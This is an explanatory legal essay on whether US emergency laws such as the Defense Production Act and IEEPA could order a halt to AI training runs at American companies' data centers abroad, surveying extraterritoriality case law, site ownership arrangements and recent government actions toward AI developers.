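# Can US emergency laws halt AI training at American companies' sites abroad?

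## What would a halt order to an American site abroad involve?

American technology companies are building and renting large AI data centers outside the United States, some of them in the Persian Gulf. Meanwhile, advocacy groups, members of Congress and some heads of AI companies have called for government powers over dangerous AI systems. This raises the question of whether a US president could stop the training of an AI model in another country because the company behind it is American. A halt order, meaning a binding US government order to stop a training run, would need authority from an existing law. The obvious candidates are the emergency statutes, which give the president extra economic powers for national defense or after a declared national emergency. The two most important are the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA).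 No president appears to have issued a halt order under any law, so the answer has to be worked out from the text of the laws, court decisions on other subjects and the practice of US agencies.

### Who can stop a training run

In a training run, software feeds a model data and gradually adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model can do. The largest runs use clusters of tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The software saves a copy of the weights at intervals, so stopping a run loses very little work. Anyone with the latest copy and enough chips can resume the run in another building or country, and an order limited to one site would not prevent that.

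The drafters would also have to define training. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill, which Congress has not passed, that would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The pause would cover training a system, modifying it and fine-tuning it (giving an existing model further training). Without similar wording, a company could stop the main run and continue with a smaller one that starts from the saved weights.

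Several people can stop a training run. Engineers with the right credentials can cancel the job from the data hall or from a laptop on another continent. The site's operator can cut the power or the network connection, a cruder method that does not need the engineers' help. The owner of the chips, if that is someone else, can withdraw them from the customer. The parent company's executives usually have no direct access to the cluster, but they can instruct the engineers, dismiss them, and stop paying the rent. A halt order works if it binds at least one person who can end the run and nobody else is able and willing to restart it.

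### One company, four arrangements

Suppose a Delaware corporation with headquarters in California is training a new model in a Gulf state. About twenty of its American engineers work in the data hall, and others start, monitor and repair the job from California. The same run on the same chips could take place under any of four legal arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs the site | Who owns the building and chips | The Delaware company's hold over the site |
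|---|---|---|---|
| Branch site | The Delaware company itself, with no separate local company | The Delaware company | Direct: the site is part of the company |
| Subsidiary site | A locally incorporated company | That local company | Complete ownership, including the power to replace the board |
| Joint-venture site | A local company in which the Delaware company has 40 percent and a fund of the host state has 60 percent | The joint company | A minority of the votes, plus whatever the contract gives it |
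| Leased site | An unrelated foreign company | That foreign company | A contract for computing capacity |

The differences among the four cases matter mainly when someone refuses to cooperate, since otherwise engineers in California could stop the run with the same command in each. If the Delaware company defies the US government, officials need another person or company they can order to stop the run. If it obeys but the host state wants the run to continue, the owner of the building and the chips may be able to continue it without the Delaware company.

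### What real foreign sites look like

Real projects are more complicated than the table suggests. The best known is Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. According to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre*, G42, a state-backed Emirati technology company, is leading construction of a one-gigawatt cluster within a planned five-gigawatt campus. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are to manage the cluster's operations. The American chip designer Nvidia supplies the computing systems, but Verdict does not name their future owner. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, uses the name for the whole campus and reports the minister's cost estimate, which is about 50 percent above the spring 2025 forecast. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), a rather promotional article, identifies the developer as Khazna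 Data Centres, a unit of G42, and puts completion of the first phase in the third quarter of 2026.

Stargate UAE is closest to a leased site, except that Americans are supposed to run it. In a pure leased site, the landlord's staff control the power and the machines, and the American customer has only its passwords and its contract. In Abu Dhabi, if the published plan holds, employees of two American companies would operate the equipment on site, in a building that an Emirati company developed. The site may not be used to train a frontier model, however. Larry Ellison of Oracle presented the project as a way for Emirati agencies and institutions to connect their data to advanced models. That means running models, which takes far less coordination between chips than training a large one.

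OpenAI also rents data centers in the United States. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* cites a report that OpenAI tried to build its own data centers, could not raise the money, and went back to relying on partners. In one American project, OpenAI signs the long-term lease and controls the design, while a SoftBank subsidiary develops and owns the facility. The same article says the original Stargate joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had hired no staff and was developing no data centers more than a year after its announcement, so the terms "partner" and "joint venture" in a press release are poor evidence of who owns a site.

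Microsoft's data center in Dublin is a clearer example of a subsidiary site. It was part of the operations of a wholly owned Irish company at the time of the Microsoft Ireland litigation, a dispute over an American warrant for customers' emails stored there, not over AI training. Microsoft's position in the Emirates is less clear. Khaleej Times reports that the company plans to spend more than $7.9 billion there from 2026 through 2029, but that figure doesn't show which company owns the buildings or the chips. Microsoft also announced in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Khazna is a unit of G42, so if Microsoft trained a model in a Khazna hall, its landlord would belong to a company that Microsoft partly owns. This would be close to a joint-venture site, except that Microsoft's stake would be in the landlord's parent company. Branch sites are probably the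 rarest of the four types, because companies usually prefer a local entity for reasons of tax, licensing and liability.

American companies in the Gulf also have other business with their hosts. *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati state oil company ADNOC announced a multi-year partnership on November 2, 2026 to use AI in oil production. A company with such ties would risk a good deal by obeying a US halt order against Abu Dhabi's wishes, and would also risk something by refusing.

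### Congress on training that moves abroad

Lawmakers raised concerns about the move abroad early, though mostly for reasons other than the power to stop a training run. In May 2025, after President Trump announced chip deals in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi, Senate Democrats wrote to the secretaries of state and commerce that the deals encouraged companies to "offshore data infrastructure to the highest bidder". They also complained that American start-ups were waiting years for advanced chips while the Gulf orders went ahead.

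Two months later the administration adopted a policy of promoting exports of the whole American AI "stack", from chips to applications, according to National Law Review's *The White House Unveils Aggressive AI Export Strategy* (2025). Senators Elizabeth Warren (D-MA) and Mike Rounds (R-SD) responded in a letter of July 31, 2025 about the planned replacement for the Biden administration's limits on AI chip exports. They wanted the new rule to give companies a reason to keep most of the computing used to train frontier models in the United States. Nextgov's *Senators call for robust security protocols over US-owned AI datacenters* (2025) quotes their statement that multinationals were "attracted by generous subsidies and preferential treatment" abroad. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the senators argued that AI training could leave the country as semiconductor and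 solar manufacturing had in earlier decades. The Senate Banking Committee's release on the letter (2025) also quotes them on lost jobs and the danger that others would misuse exported technology.

These arguments about industry and security also matter for halt orders, because each training run that moves abroad puts the machines outside the territory where American officials can act directly. The more recent worry in Congress is about Chinese companies. In November 2026, after reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on restricted Nvidia chips, Senator Maria Cantwell demanded that the Commerce Department close loopholes involving overseas data centers, according to Yeni Şafak's *US senator demands 'immediate action' on China AI chip loopholes*.

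### The two emergency statutes

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War. It lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which the Act defines broadly. The first Trump administration used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to have General Motors make ventilators. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical account from the libertarian Cato Institute, regards it as a wartime measure that presidents of both parties have turned into a general tool of economic intervention. Officials may also see value in merely threatening to use it. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report of November 2026 that Pentagon leaders discussed the Act as leverage to get Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, which a Pentagon official denied.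 All of these uses aim to make a company do something, and it is much less clear whether the Act's wording also lets the president make a company stop.

IEEPA, by contrast, is normally used to prohibit things. Once the president declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States, he may block or forbid many kinds of transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Most American sanctions rest on IEEPA, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces the rules. A halt order under IEEPA would need both a foreign threat and a foreign interest. The Gulf landlord or the joint-venture partner might have such an interest, but a foreign threat is harder to show when the danger comes from an American company's own model.

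### The nearest thing to a precedent

The closest the government has come to a halt order is a letter that the Commerce Department sent on June 12, 2026 to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The department ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic disputed the reasoning but complied. A law firm's note in the National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable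 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The letter to Anthropic is a suggestive but quite limited precedent for stopping a training run abroad. One letter to a company in California affected what people all over the world could do, and no American official had to leave the country. But the letter cut off the use of finished models, which Anthropic served from machines it controlled, and did not affect training. It also does not seem to have rested on an emergency statute. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely source, since the act allows Commerce to inform a company privately that it needs a license. The order could be challenged even on that basis. Rozenshtein found the theory plausible on its face but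 doubted that using a model remotely is an "export", and an essay for the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter put a license requirement on the models themselves without identifying any controlled item that they would help someone make.

Pressure can also work without a formal order. In August 2026, five Democratic senators said OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

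The present White House looks unlikely to issue a halt order. In September 2026 Trump promised in a post not to "hinder or stifle" the industry (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*), and the AI safety accord he signed with company heads that month is voluntary (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). A bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns was still in committee in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill suggests that its sponsors do not think current law is enough.

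### Permission, reach, persons and enforcement

It is easy to ask whether the president "can" stop the run in the Gulf and to get a muddled answer, because the word covers four separate legal questions:

- Does the law permit a stop? A power to direct production may not include a power to forbid it.
- Does the law apply abroad? American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise.
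- Whom does it bind? The Delaware company, an American engineer in the data hall, a local subsidiary and a foreign landlord are four different legal persons, and a rule may cover some of them and miss the rest.
- Can the government enforce it? A valid order is of little use if nobody who can end the run has anything to fear from ignoring it.

A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the others. The letter to Anthropic took effect the same evening, while lawyers were still arguing over whether the law permitted it.

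The last two questions turn on a distinction in international law between two kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for conduct, and it can extend to some conduct abroad, most plainly that of the state's own citizens. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to carry the rules out physically, and it stops at the border unless the host state consents. Congress could make it a crime for an American engineer to keep the Gulf run going. US marshals still could not walk into the data hall and turn off the power, unless the host government let them in. (Corporate nationality complicates the first half of this, because international law generally treats a subsidiary as a national of the state where it is incorporated.)

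Without anyone else's consent, the United States can enforce a halt order only at home, by fining the American company, seizing its American assets, and arresting its engineers when they return. At a branch site, that pressure falls directly on the company that owns the machines, but at a leased site it falls only on the tenant. If the tenant obeys, its engineers log out and it stops paying rent, but the chips and perhaps a saved copy of the weights are still in the landlord's building. A host state that wanted the model could look for other engineers to finish training it.

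## How do US courts decide whether a statute applies abroad?

If a statute says nothing about other countries, US courts will normally read it as applying only within the United States, even when the defendant is an American company. Lawyers call this the presumption against extraterritoriality. It is a rule for interpreting statutes, so Congress can still regulate a good deal of conduct abroad if it makes that intention clear enough. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abitron Austria GmbH v. Hetronic International, Inc.* (2023) justified the presumption by saying that applying American law to conduct in other countries can cause friction with their governments, and that Congress generally has domestic problems in mind when it legislates.

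A president's power to issue a halt order under a statute extends abroad only if courts read the statute as applying there.

### American employers and American workers

In *Foley Bros., Inc. v. Filardo* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a federal overtime law applied to an American working in Iraq and Iran. Foley Bros., an American contractor building public works there for the US government, hired Filardo as a cook in 1942. He often worked more than eight hours a day. The federal Eight Hour Law covered "every contract" to which the United States was a party and required time and a half after eight hours. New York's highest court thought that "every contract" had to include government contracts for work abroad.

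The Supreme Court disagreed. Foley Bros. conceded that Congress could have extended the law to Iraq, so the only question was whether it had. The justices found nothing about foreign countries in the text or the legislative history. The law also did not distinguish between citizens and foreigners. If it applied to Filardo in Iran, it would also set the hours of an Iranian working beside him, and the justices would not attribute that intention to Congress without clear words. The same problem would arise at a data center in the Gulf, where a law that doesn't mention nationality would apply to the Emirati technicians if it applied to the American engineers.

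According to *Private Litigation as a Foreign Relations Problem*, the Supreme Court did not rest another holding on the presumption for about forty years, until *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), usually called Aramco. Ali Boureslan, a naturalized American born in Lebanon, worked in Saudi Arabia for Aramco, a Delaware corporation with its main office in Dhahran. After Aramco dismissed him, he alleged discrimination by race, religion and national origin under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Commission, which enforces Title VII, took his side, and the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the law covered an American corporation's treatment of an American citizen abroad. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that it did not.

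In Aramco, the Supreme Court held that Title VII did not apply abroad, even though the employer and the employee were both American and a federal agency supported the broader reading. A company's American nationality therefore does not settle whether a statute applies to its sites abroad. Congress changed the result later the same year by amending Title VII to protect American citizens who work abroad for American employers or for foreign companies that an American employer controls. The amendment is a useful model, since a halt statute in similar terms would expressly cover both branch and subsidiary sites.

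The gap matters for IEEPA because Congress passed it in 1977, when the Court had not relied on the presumption for almost thirty years. Courts still apply the modern test to older statutes, as in the next leading case, which concerned a law from 1934.

### How one question became two

In that case, Morrison v. National Australia Bank (2010), the fraud allegedly began in Florida and the investors bought their shares in Australia. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed traces the claim to accounting errors at the bank's Florida subsidiary, which the bank repeated in its public filings. The investors sued under the main antifraud provision of the Securities Exchange Act. Lower courts had applied that provision to dealings abroad for more than forty years (Stephan 2010, *Morrison v. Nat’l Australia Bank Ltd*), but the Supreme Court rejected the practice. The vote was 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Morrison v.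 National Australia Bank*).

Justice Scalia wrote that if a statute gives no clear indication of application abroad, "it has none" (quoted by Bloomberg BNA). The investors also argued that the errors in Florida made their case a domestic one. Scalia replied that most cases with a foreign element also involve some activity in the United States, and that the presumption would be a "craven watchdog" if any such activity were enough to defeat it. He asked instead what the provision was chiefly about, which he called its focus. Here that was the purchase and sale of securities, which had taken place in Australia.

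Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum (2013) carried the presumption into human rights law. Nigerians living in the United States accused Dutch, British and Nigerian oil companies of helping the Nigerian government in violent attacks on protesters. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a law of 1789 that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. As Vladeck, in *The Rise and Fall of the Alien Tort Statute*, explains, the Court required claims to "touch and concern" American territory strongly enough to overcome the presumption. A corporate presence in the United States did not meet that standard. This part of Kiobel is bad news for an order aimed at a foreign landlord whose main American connection is an office in New York. (The statute itself is now nearly a dead letter for such suits. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Decides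 Cisco and Cimex*, the Court ruled in 2026 that judges may not recognize any new claims under it.)

The Court put the pieces together in RJR Nabisco v. European Community (2016). The European Community and, according to Howe's *Opinion analysis*, twenty-six of its member states accused the tobacco company of laundering drug money through cigarette sales. They sued under RICO, the federal racketeering law. Justice Alito's opinion turned the earlier cases into a test with two steps:

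- Has Congress given a clear, affirmative indication that the provision applies abroad? If so, it applies abroad, within whatever limits Congress set.
- If it has not, did the conduct relevant to the provision's focus take place in the United States? If so, the court may apply the provision even though other conduct occurred abroad. If not, the case fails, whatever else happened in the United States.

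RICO passed the first step even though it has no general statement that it applies abroad. It punishes a pattern of other listed crimes, and one of them, money laundering, expressly applies to Americans who commit it abroad. Alito concluded that RICO's criminal provisions apply abroad to the same extent as the listed crimes. The European governments still lost, because four of the seven participating justices found no clear indication that RICO's separate provision for private lawsuits covered injuries suffered abroad.

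Both parts of the ruling matter for emergency statutes. Courts examine each provision separately, so a clear reference to foreign countries in a penalty section may not show that the section granting the power applies abroad. A law's structure can also indicate that it applies abroad. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) emphasizes Alito's remark that an express statement is "not essential". In practice the standard is still strict. By 2023 the Court was asking whether Congress had "affirmatively and unmistakably" instructed that a provision should apply to foreign conduct.

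### Where the relevant conduct happened

People in several countries can contribute to one training run. WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical (2018) is the most encouraging precedent for a government trying to regulate such a run. ION made components in the United States for systems that survey the ocean floor and shipped them to customers abroad, who assembled systems that competed with WesternGeco's patented one. WesternGeco sought compensation for contracts it lost overseas. The Supreme Court allowed it because the infringing act was supplying the components from the United States. By the same logic, a law against supplying software or model weights from California for a dangerous run would have a domestic application even if all the computing took place in Abu Dhabi.

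Three years later the Court decided Nestlé v. Doe. Former child laborers from Mali, who said traffickers had taken them to cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, had sued two American companies over the forced labor there. In Vladeck's summary, the Court held that "general corporate activity", meaning operational decisions made in American boardrooms, was too little domestic conduct to support the suit. An American parent that merely approves the budget of a foreign training run looks more like Nestlé than like ION.

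The justices then disagreed over how to apply the test. In Abitron, Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, sued six foreign parties that had started putting its brand on their own products. They sold most of these products in Europe and some directly into the United States. A jury awarded about $96 million for sales worldwide, and the appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that the foreign sales had substantial effects in the United States.

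All nine justices thought this went too far. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Abitron Eliminates Circuit Tests but Causes More Confusion* points out that they agreed on the first step and divided 5–4 on the second. The trademark act defines commerce as "all commerce which may lawfully be regulated by Congress", and Congress can lawfully regulate foreign commerce. But the justices said the definition was not clear enough to overcome the presumption, because words such as "all", "any" and "every" do not do so.

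On the second step, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kagan and Barrett, thought that the trademark provisions focus on protecting consumers from confusion. She reasoned that applying the law is therefore domestic if American consumers are likely to be confused, even if the seller did everything abroad. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, said that after finding a provision's focus, a court must also ask where the conduct relevant to that focus happened. Here that conduct was the infringing use of the mark in commerce, so Hetronic could recover only for uses in the United States. He objected that Sotomayor's approach would treat almost any foreign conduct as domestic if it was likely to have an effect in the United States.

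*Throwback Thursday* criticizes the majority, but its author had filed a brief supporting the approach that lost. He argues that the Court looked at where the focus itself was located (the share purchase in Morrison, the injury in RJR) without looking for conduct connected to it. He suspects that Alito put the word "conduct" into the RJR opinion to prepare for a stricter rule later. *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* reports law professor Lea Brilmayer's broader complaint that Congress has to be emphatic to satisfy the first step, while judges choose which domestic contacts count at the second.

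This disagreement could decide a case about a halt order. Suppose Congress had passed a law to protect Americans from dangerous AI models, and the law didn't mention foreign countries. On Sotomayor's view, the government could argue that the law covers a training run in the Gulf because the danger reaches people in Ohio. On Alito's view, which is the law, the government would have to show that the training itself, or some legally essential part of it, takes place in the United States.

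The justices in the majority may not all agree on what counts as conduct in the United States. Justice Jackson, who cast the fifth vote, wrote separately that a company can "use" a mark in a country where it sells nothing. She gave the example of American students who buy handbags from a German company in Germany and later resell them at home. She thought the company would then be using its mark in American commerce, because buyers could still identify the bag's maker by the mark. A judge who takes such a flexible view of where conduct happens might find that engineers in California are "training" a model there, even if the computers are in Abu Dhabi.

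### Citizens abroad and crimes against the government

Some older cases were more willing to apply US law abroad. Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in Paris, refused to come home to testify in trials arising from the Teapot Dome bribery scandal. A 1926 act allowed American courts to subpoena citizens in foreign countries. In Blackmer v. United States (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines totaling $60,000 and the seizure of his American property to pay them. The justices reasoned that a citizen living abroad still owes duties to the United States, and that Congress may penalize him for failing to perform them.

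Blackmer supports a halt order directed at American engineers in the data hall, which the government could enforce in practice by taking property in the United States. It doesn't help with a statute that doesn't say whether it applies abroad, because Congress had expressly applied the 1926 act to citizens abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar point about Congress's power in Vermilya-Brown v. Connell (1948), where it applied the federal wage law to an American military base in Bermuda on land leased from Britain. That law covered the "possessions" of the United States, and the Court counted the leased base as one, but a company's rented data hall would hardly qualify.

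United States v. Bowman (1922) is the better precedent for the government when a statute does not clearly say that it applies abroad. The defendants had plotted to cheat a corporation owned by the US government over fuel oil for one of its ships, and part of the scheme took place in Rio de Janeiro. The fraud statute did not mention foreign countries, but the Court applied it to the American defendants anyway. It reasoned that the government's right to protect itself from fraud does not depend on where the fraud occurs, and that limiting the statute to US territory would leave a large gap in the law. The Court left open the case of a British defendant who was still at large. It also said that for ordinary crimes against private people and their property, Congress must say so if it wants a law to apply abroad.

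A dangerous training run is hard to place on either side of that line. Government lawyers could argue that a model capable of attacking federal networks threatens the government itself, and that a ban limited to US soil would be pointless because a company could move the run abroad. The company would answer that most of the danger falls on the general public, as with an ordinary crime. The company probably has the better argument under the modern cases, though Bowman remains good law and lower courts still use it in criminal cases.

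Steele v. Bulova Watch Co. (1952) comes closest to a general rule for Americans who do business abroad. Sidney Steele, a Texan, registered the name Bulova in Mexico, where the American watch company had not. He assembled watches in Mexico City, partly from American components, and sold them there under that name. Some of them reached the United States, and jewelers in Texas received complaints about defective "Bulovas" the company had never made. The Court allowed Bulova's suit under the same trademark law that later failed to reach most of the sales in Abitron.

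The Abitron majority did not overrule Steele, but it called the decision "narrow and factbound". The defendant in Steele had bought parts in the United States, and the confusion also occurred there. A training run abroad could resemble his business if the American company sent the chips and software from the United States and the finished model came back to American users. Since 2023, however, a court would ask which of these acts the statute prohibits.

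### Avoiding conflict with other countries' rights

A separate rule of interpretation dates from 1804, when Chief Justice Marshall wrote in Murray v. The Charming Betsy that courts should never read an act of Congress to violate international law if any other reading is possible. During an undeclared naval war with France, Congress had forbidden Americans to trade with French territories, and the captain of an American warship seized the schooner Charming Betsy on suspicion of illegal trade. Her owner, Jared Shattuck, was born in Connecticut but had become a Danish subject on the island of St. Thomas. Marshall concluded that the law did not cover Shattuck's ship.

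The Charming Betsy canon, as lawyers call this rule, overlaps with the presumption but is distinct from it. International law lets a state make rules for its own nationals abroad, so the canon would rarely protect the Delaware company at a branch site, or an American engineer anywhere. The presumption might still protect them because, as Stephan notes, the Morrison Court did not think it enough that international law permits the regulation; Congress must also provide for it.

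When the site belongs to a foreign subsidiary, both rules favor a narrow reading of the statute. The subsidiary counts as a national of the host state, so a statute that orders it to stop work in its own country is harder to justify under international law. If the text could plausibly cover either the American parent alone or its foreign subsidiaries too, Charming Betsy gives a judge reason to choose the narrower reading. But the canon doesn't override clear text, so if Congress expressly commands foreign subsidiaries, American courts will enforce the command and leave any breach of international law to diplomats.

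### Does the presumption bind a president?

The leading cases from Foley Bros. to Abitron were lawsuits for money or another remedy. A halt order would come from a president using power that Congress had delegated to him, possibly during a declared emergency. The government could argue that the presumption is meant to stop private plaintiffs and judges from accidentally causing foreign disputes, and that the president, as head of a political branch, has already weighed the diplomatic cost of his order. In Abitron, Alito warned against drawing courts into foreign policy disputes that belong to the political branches.

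That argument addresses only one of the two reasons for the presumption. The other, that Congress usually legislates for the United States, applies equally to a statute that gives power to a president, because the president has only the power that Congress put in it. Courts have also given presidents and agencies little special treatment. In Aramco the agency lost. In Foley Bros. the U.S. Supreme Court considered an executive order that suspended the Eight Hour Law at Atlantic bases leased from Britain, which implied that the president thought the law might apply there. The Court gave the order no weight as evidence of the law's reach in countries beyond American control.

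An appeals court has also applied the presumption to a government order. In 2004, it reviewed a National Labor Relations Board order against Asplundh, an American tree-care company that had dismissed two workers who had complained about conditions during a temporary assignment in Ottawa. The court held that the National Labor Relations Act does not apply outside US territory, so the Board had no power over what happened in Ottawa. The Board's order is close to a halt order because a federal body was commanding an American company over its conduct abroad. However, the Board is a regulator and does not have the president's role in foreign affairs.

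The presumption has sometimes helped presidents. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered the Coast Guard to intercept Haitians at sea and return them to Haiti without checking whether they were refugees. Lawyers for the Haitians argued that this violated a statute against returning people to persecution. In Sale v. Haitian Centers Council (1993) the Supreme Court held, 8–1, that the statute did not apply on the high seas, and said that the presumption has special force where foreign and military affairs are involved. However, the statute in Sale limited the president's power, while an order to halt AI training would need a statute that grants power.

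Government lawyers might also argue that the focus of a delegation is the president's decision, which he makes in Washington. A court would be unlikely to accept this, because every power delegated to a president would then have worldwide reach. Courts may also hesitate when a president claims a sweeping new power under an old law, a concern that the Supreme Court addresses through the major questions doctrine. The presumption therefore probably binds a president in court much as it binds a private plaintiff, though judges would probably be somewhat more sympathetic to a president if the emergency is real and the foreign government has not objected. In practice, however, a private plaintiff has to win before the defendant must do anything, whereas a company that receives a presidential order has to decide at once whether to comply.

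### A statute that mentions no place

Suppose an act of Congress reads only, "The President may prohibit dangerous training runs," and the president uses it to stop the Delaware company's run in the Gulf.

The government almost certainly loses at the first step. The sentence doesn't mention foreign countries, and adding "all" or "any" would not help. The government's strongest argument, based on Bowman, is that a ban limited to US territory would fail because training runs can easily move abroad. That might persuade a few judges, but Congress knows how to address territory when it wants to, as it did in a clause of the DPA.

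The second step is much less certain. The act prohibits training runs, so the relevant conduct is training. At the branch site, part of the team works from California, while the chips and the other twenty or so engineers are in the Gulf. The government would argue that the company conducts the run from California, much as ION supplied its components from the United States. The company would argue that training consists of the computation, which takes place entirely abroad, and that the work done remotely from California is the "other conduct" that Alito told courts to disregard. The Supreme Court has not decided where a remotely controlled training run takes place. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced a related question when it applied the focus test to emails stored in Ireland.

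The government has a reasonable case if the California engineers make the decisions that keep the run going. If the company moved all of those engineers to the Gulf, hardly anything relevant would be left in the United States, and the company's Delaware charter wouldn't help the government, just as Aramco's didn't help Boureslan.

The second step gives much the same result at the subsidiary site, because it depends on where the conduct happened, which has little to do with corporate form. If engineers in California operate the subsidiary's cluster, the government can make the same argument as before. If the subsidiary's own staff run the job and the parent only supplies money and approves plans, the case looks like Nestlé and the government should lose. The two sites differ because of Charming Betsy and the question of whom the order binds. Even if a court found enough conduct in California,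 it would hesitate to read a silent statute as a command to a foreign company's staff in their own country.

Congress could change these results by wording the act more explicitly. If it covered training runs "by any United States person, wherever located", the branch site would pass the first step, and a court would not need to look for conduct in California. The act would probably still not cover the subsidiary, because it is not a United States person under the usual definition. To include it, Congress would have to add foreign companies that Americans own or control, as it did for Title VII in 1991.

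Under a statute that doesn't say whether it applies abroad, the president could also issue a narrower order forbidding anyone in the United States to start, supervise or repair the training run. A court would readily treat that as a domestic application. The engineers in California would have to log out, but the twenty people in the data hall abroad could keep the job running and, if it failed, restart it from the last saved copy of the weights.

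## Can the Defense Production Act be used to stop work?

No provision of the DPA gives the president a general power to prohibit work. The case for a halt order rests mainly on his power to allocate, which means deciding who may use something and for what purpose. To set aside questions of territory for now, suppose the Delaware company has moved its training run from the Gulf to a cluster in Texas. The president could probably use the DPA to clear that cluster for defense work, which would also stop the run. If he had no use for the chips and wanted to stop the run because the model was dangerous, his case would be considerably weaker.

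### What the Act lets a president order

The president's main powers to give companies orders are in Title I of the Act. The central provision, section 4511(a) in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, lets him do three things when he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense":

- He can require a company to perform certain contracts before its other contracts. Officials do this by putting a priority rating on an order.
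- He can require any person he finds capable of the work to accept such contracts in the first place.
- He can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks necessary.

The Act's definition of "person" includes corporations. Its definition of "facility" covers most buildings and the services that go with using them, so a data center easily qualifies. "National defense" covers military and energy programs, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president worried about a model that could attack power grids could cite this definition.

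The Defense Production Act's wording makes it hard to use to stop work. The president may prioritize contracts, require companies to accept them, and allocate materials, services and facilities, all of which are ways of getting the government something it needs. Congress's findings at the start of the Act are likewise about keeping American industry able to supply the country's defense, not about dangerous products. They mention "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes".

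### Filling the cluster with government work

The most conventional way to stop the run is to place a rated order for the computing capacity it occupies. Rated orders are routine, and the Pentagon alone places about 300,000 a year, according to *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021). Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who now teaches law, thinks the government might use the same power to get priority access to cloud computing.

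Using a rated order to stop AI training works best against a cloud company. If an AI developer rents its cluster, the cloud company is performing a contract, and a rated order from the Pentagon takes priority over that contract. This works less well against a developer that owns its cluster and trains only its own models. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject a rated order for "a service not performed", and such a developer doesn't rent out chips. Baker finds the Act itself unclear on whether the government can make a company accept a contract for something it doesn't ordinarily supply. Federal emergency officials think it can, and Baker thinks Congress should have made that explicit.

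The order also has to be genuine. The government would have to pay for the capacity, and at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 50,000 chips would cost $3.6 million a day. The regulations require a company to rearrange its other work only if it can't otherwise deliver on time, so a developer with spare chips elsewhere could fill the order and continue training. If the government rented the whole cluster and left it idle, the company would argue in court that the contract was a sham. A similar argument worked in 2019, when the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason seemed contrived.

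### Allocating the cluster away from training

The government has a better argument under the allocation power, which doesn't depend on a contract. The president would find that large computing clusters are facilities important to national defense and allocate the company's cluster to purposes other than training. The company could still use its chips to run existing models, for example, but not to update a new model's weights.

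The Act's wording supports this reading quite well. The president may allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks appropriate, and "no training above a certain size" looks like a condition. The Commerce Department's regulations go further and describe a kind of allocation order, called a directive, that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item or to stop using selected facilities for a purpose. So the department that would probably issue the order already interprets "allocate" to include stopping work.

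Baker calls the language broad, "if not breathtaking", and imagines a president using it to allocate electricity, cloud storage and computing power during a national security crisis. But he reports that the executive branch has hardly used the power since the Korean War, apart from designating airliners for a reserve fleet, so nobody knows what its conditions and limits mean in practice. He wants Congress and the Justice Department to clarify them before a crisis.

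Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, reaches a similar view from a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted an AI company to do more. He thinks the broad allocation language favors the government when it only changes the terms on which a company supplies an existing product, but he is more doubtful when officials want the company to make something new. An order to stop training would avoid that problem because it doesn't require the company to make anything. The problem with such an order is that the government may get nothing from it.

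I would put most weight on that objection. To allocate something ordinarily means to assign it to a person or a use. The government allocates chips if it takes them from a training run and gives them to a cyberdefense agency. But if making the chips sit idle because it fears the model also counted as allocating them, "allocate" would mean "forbid".

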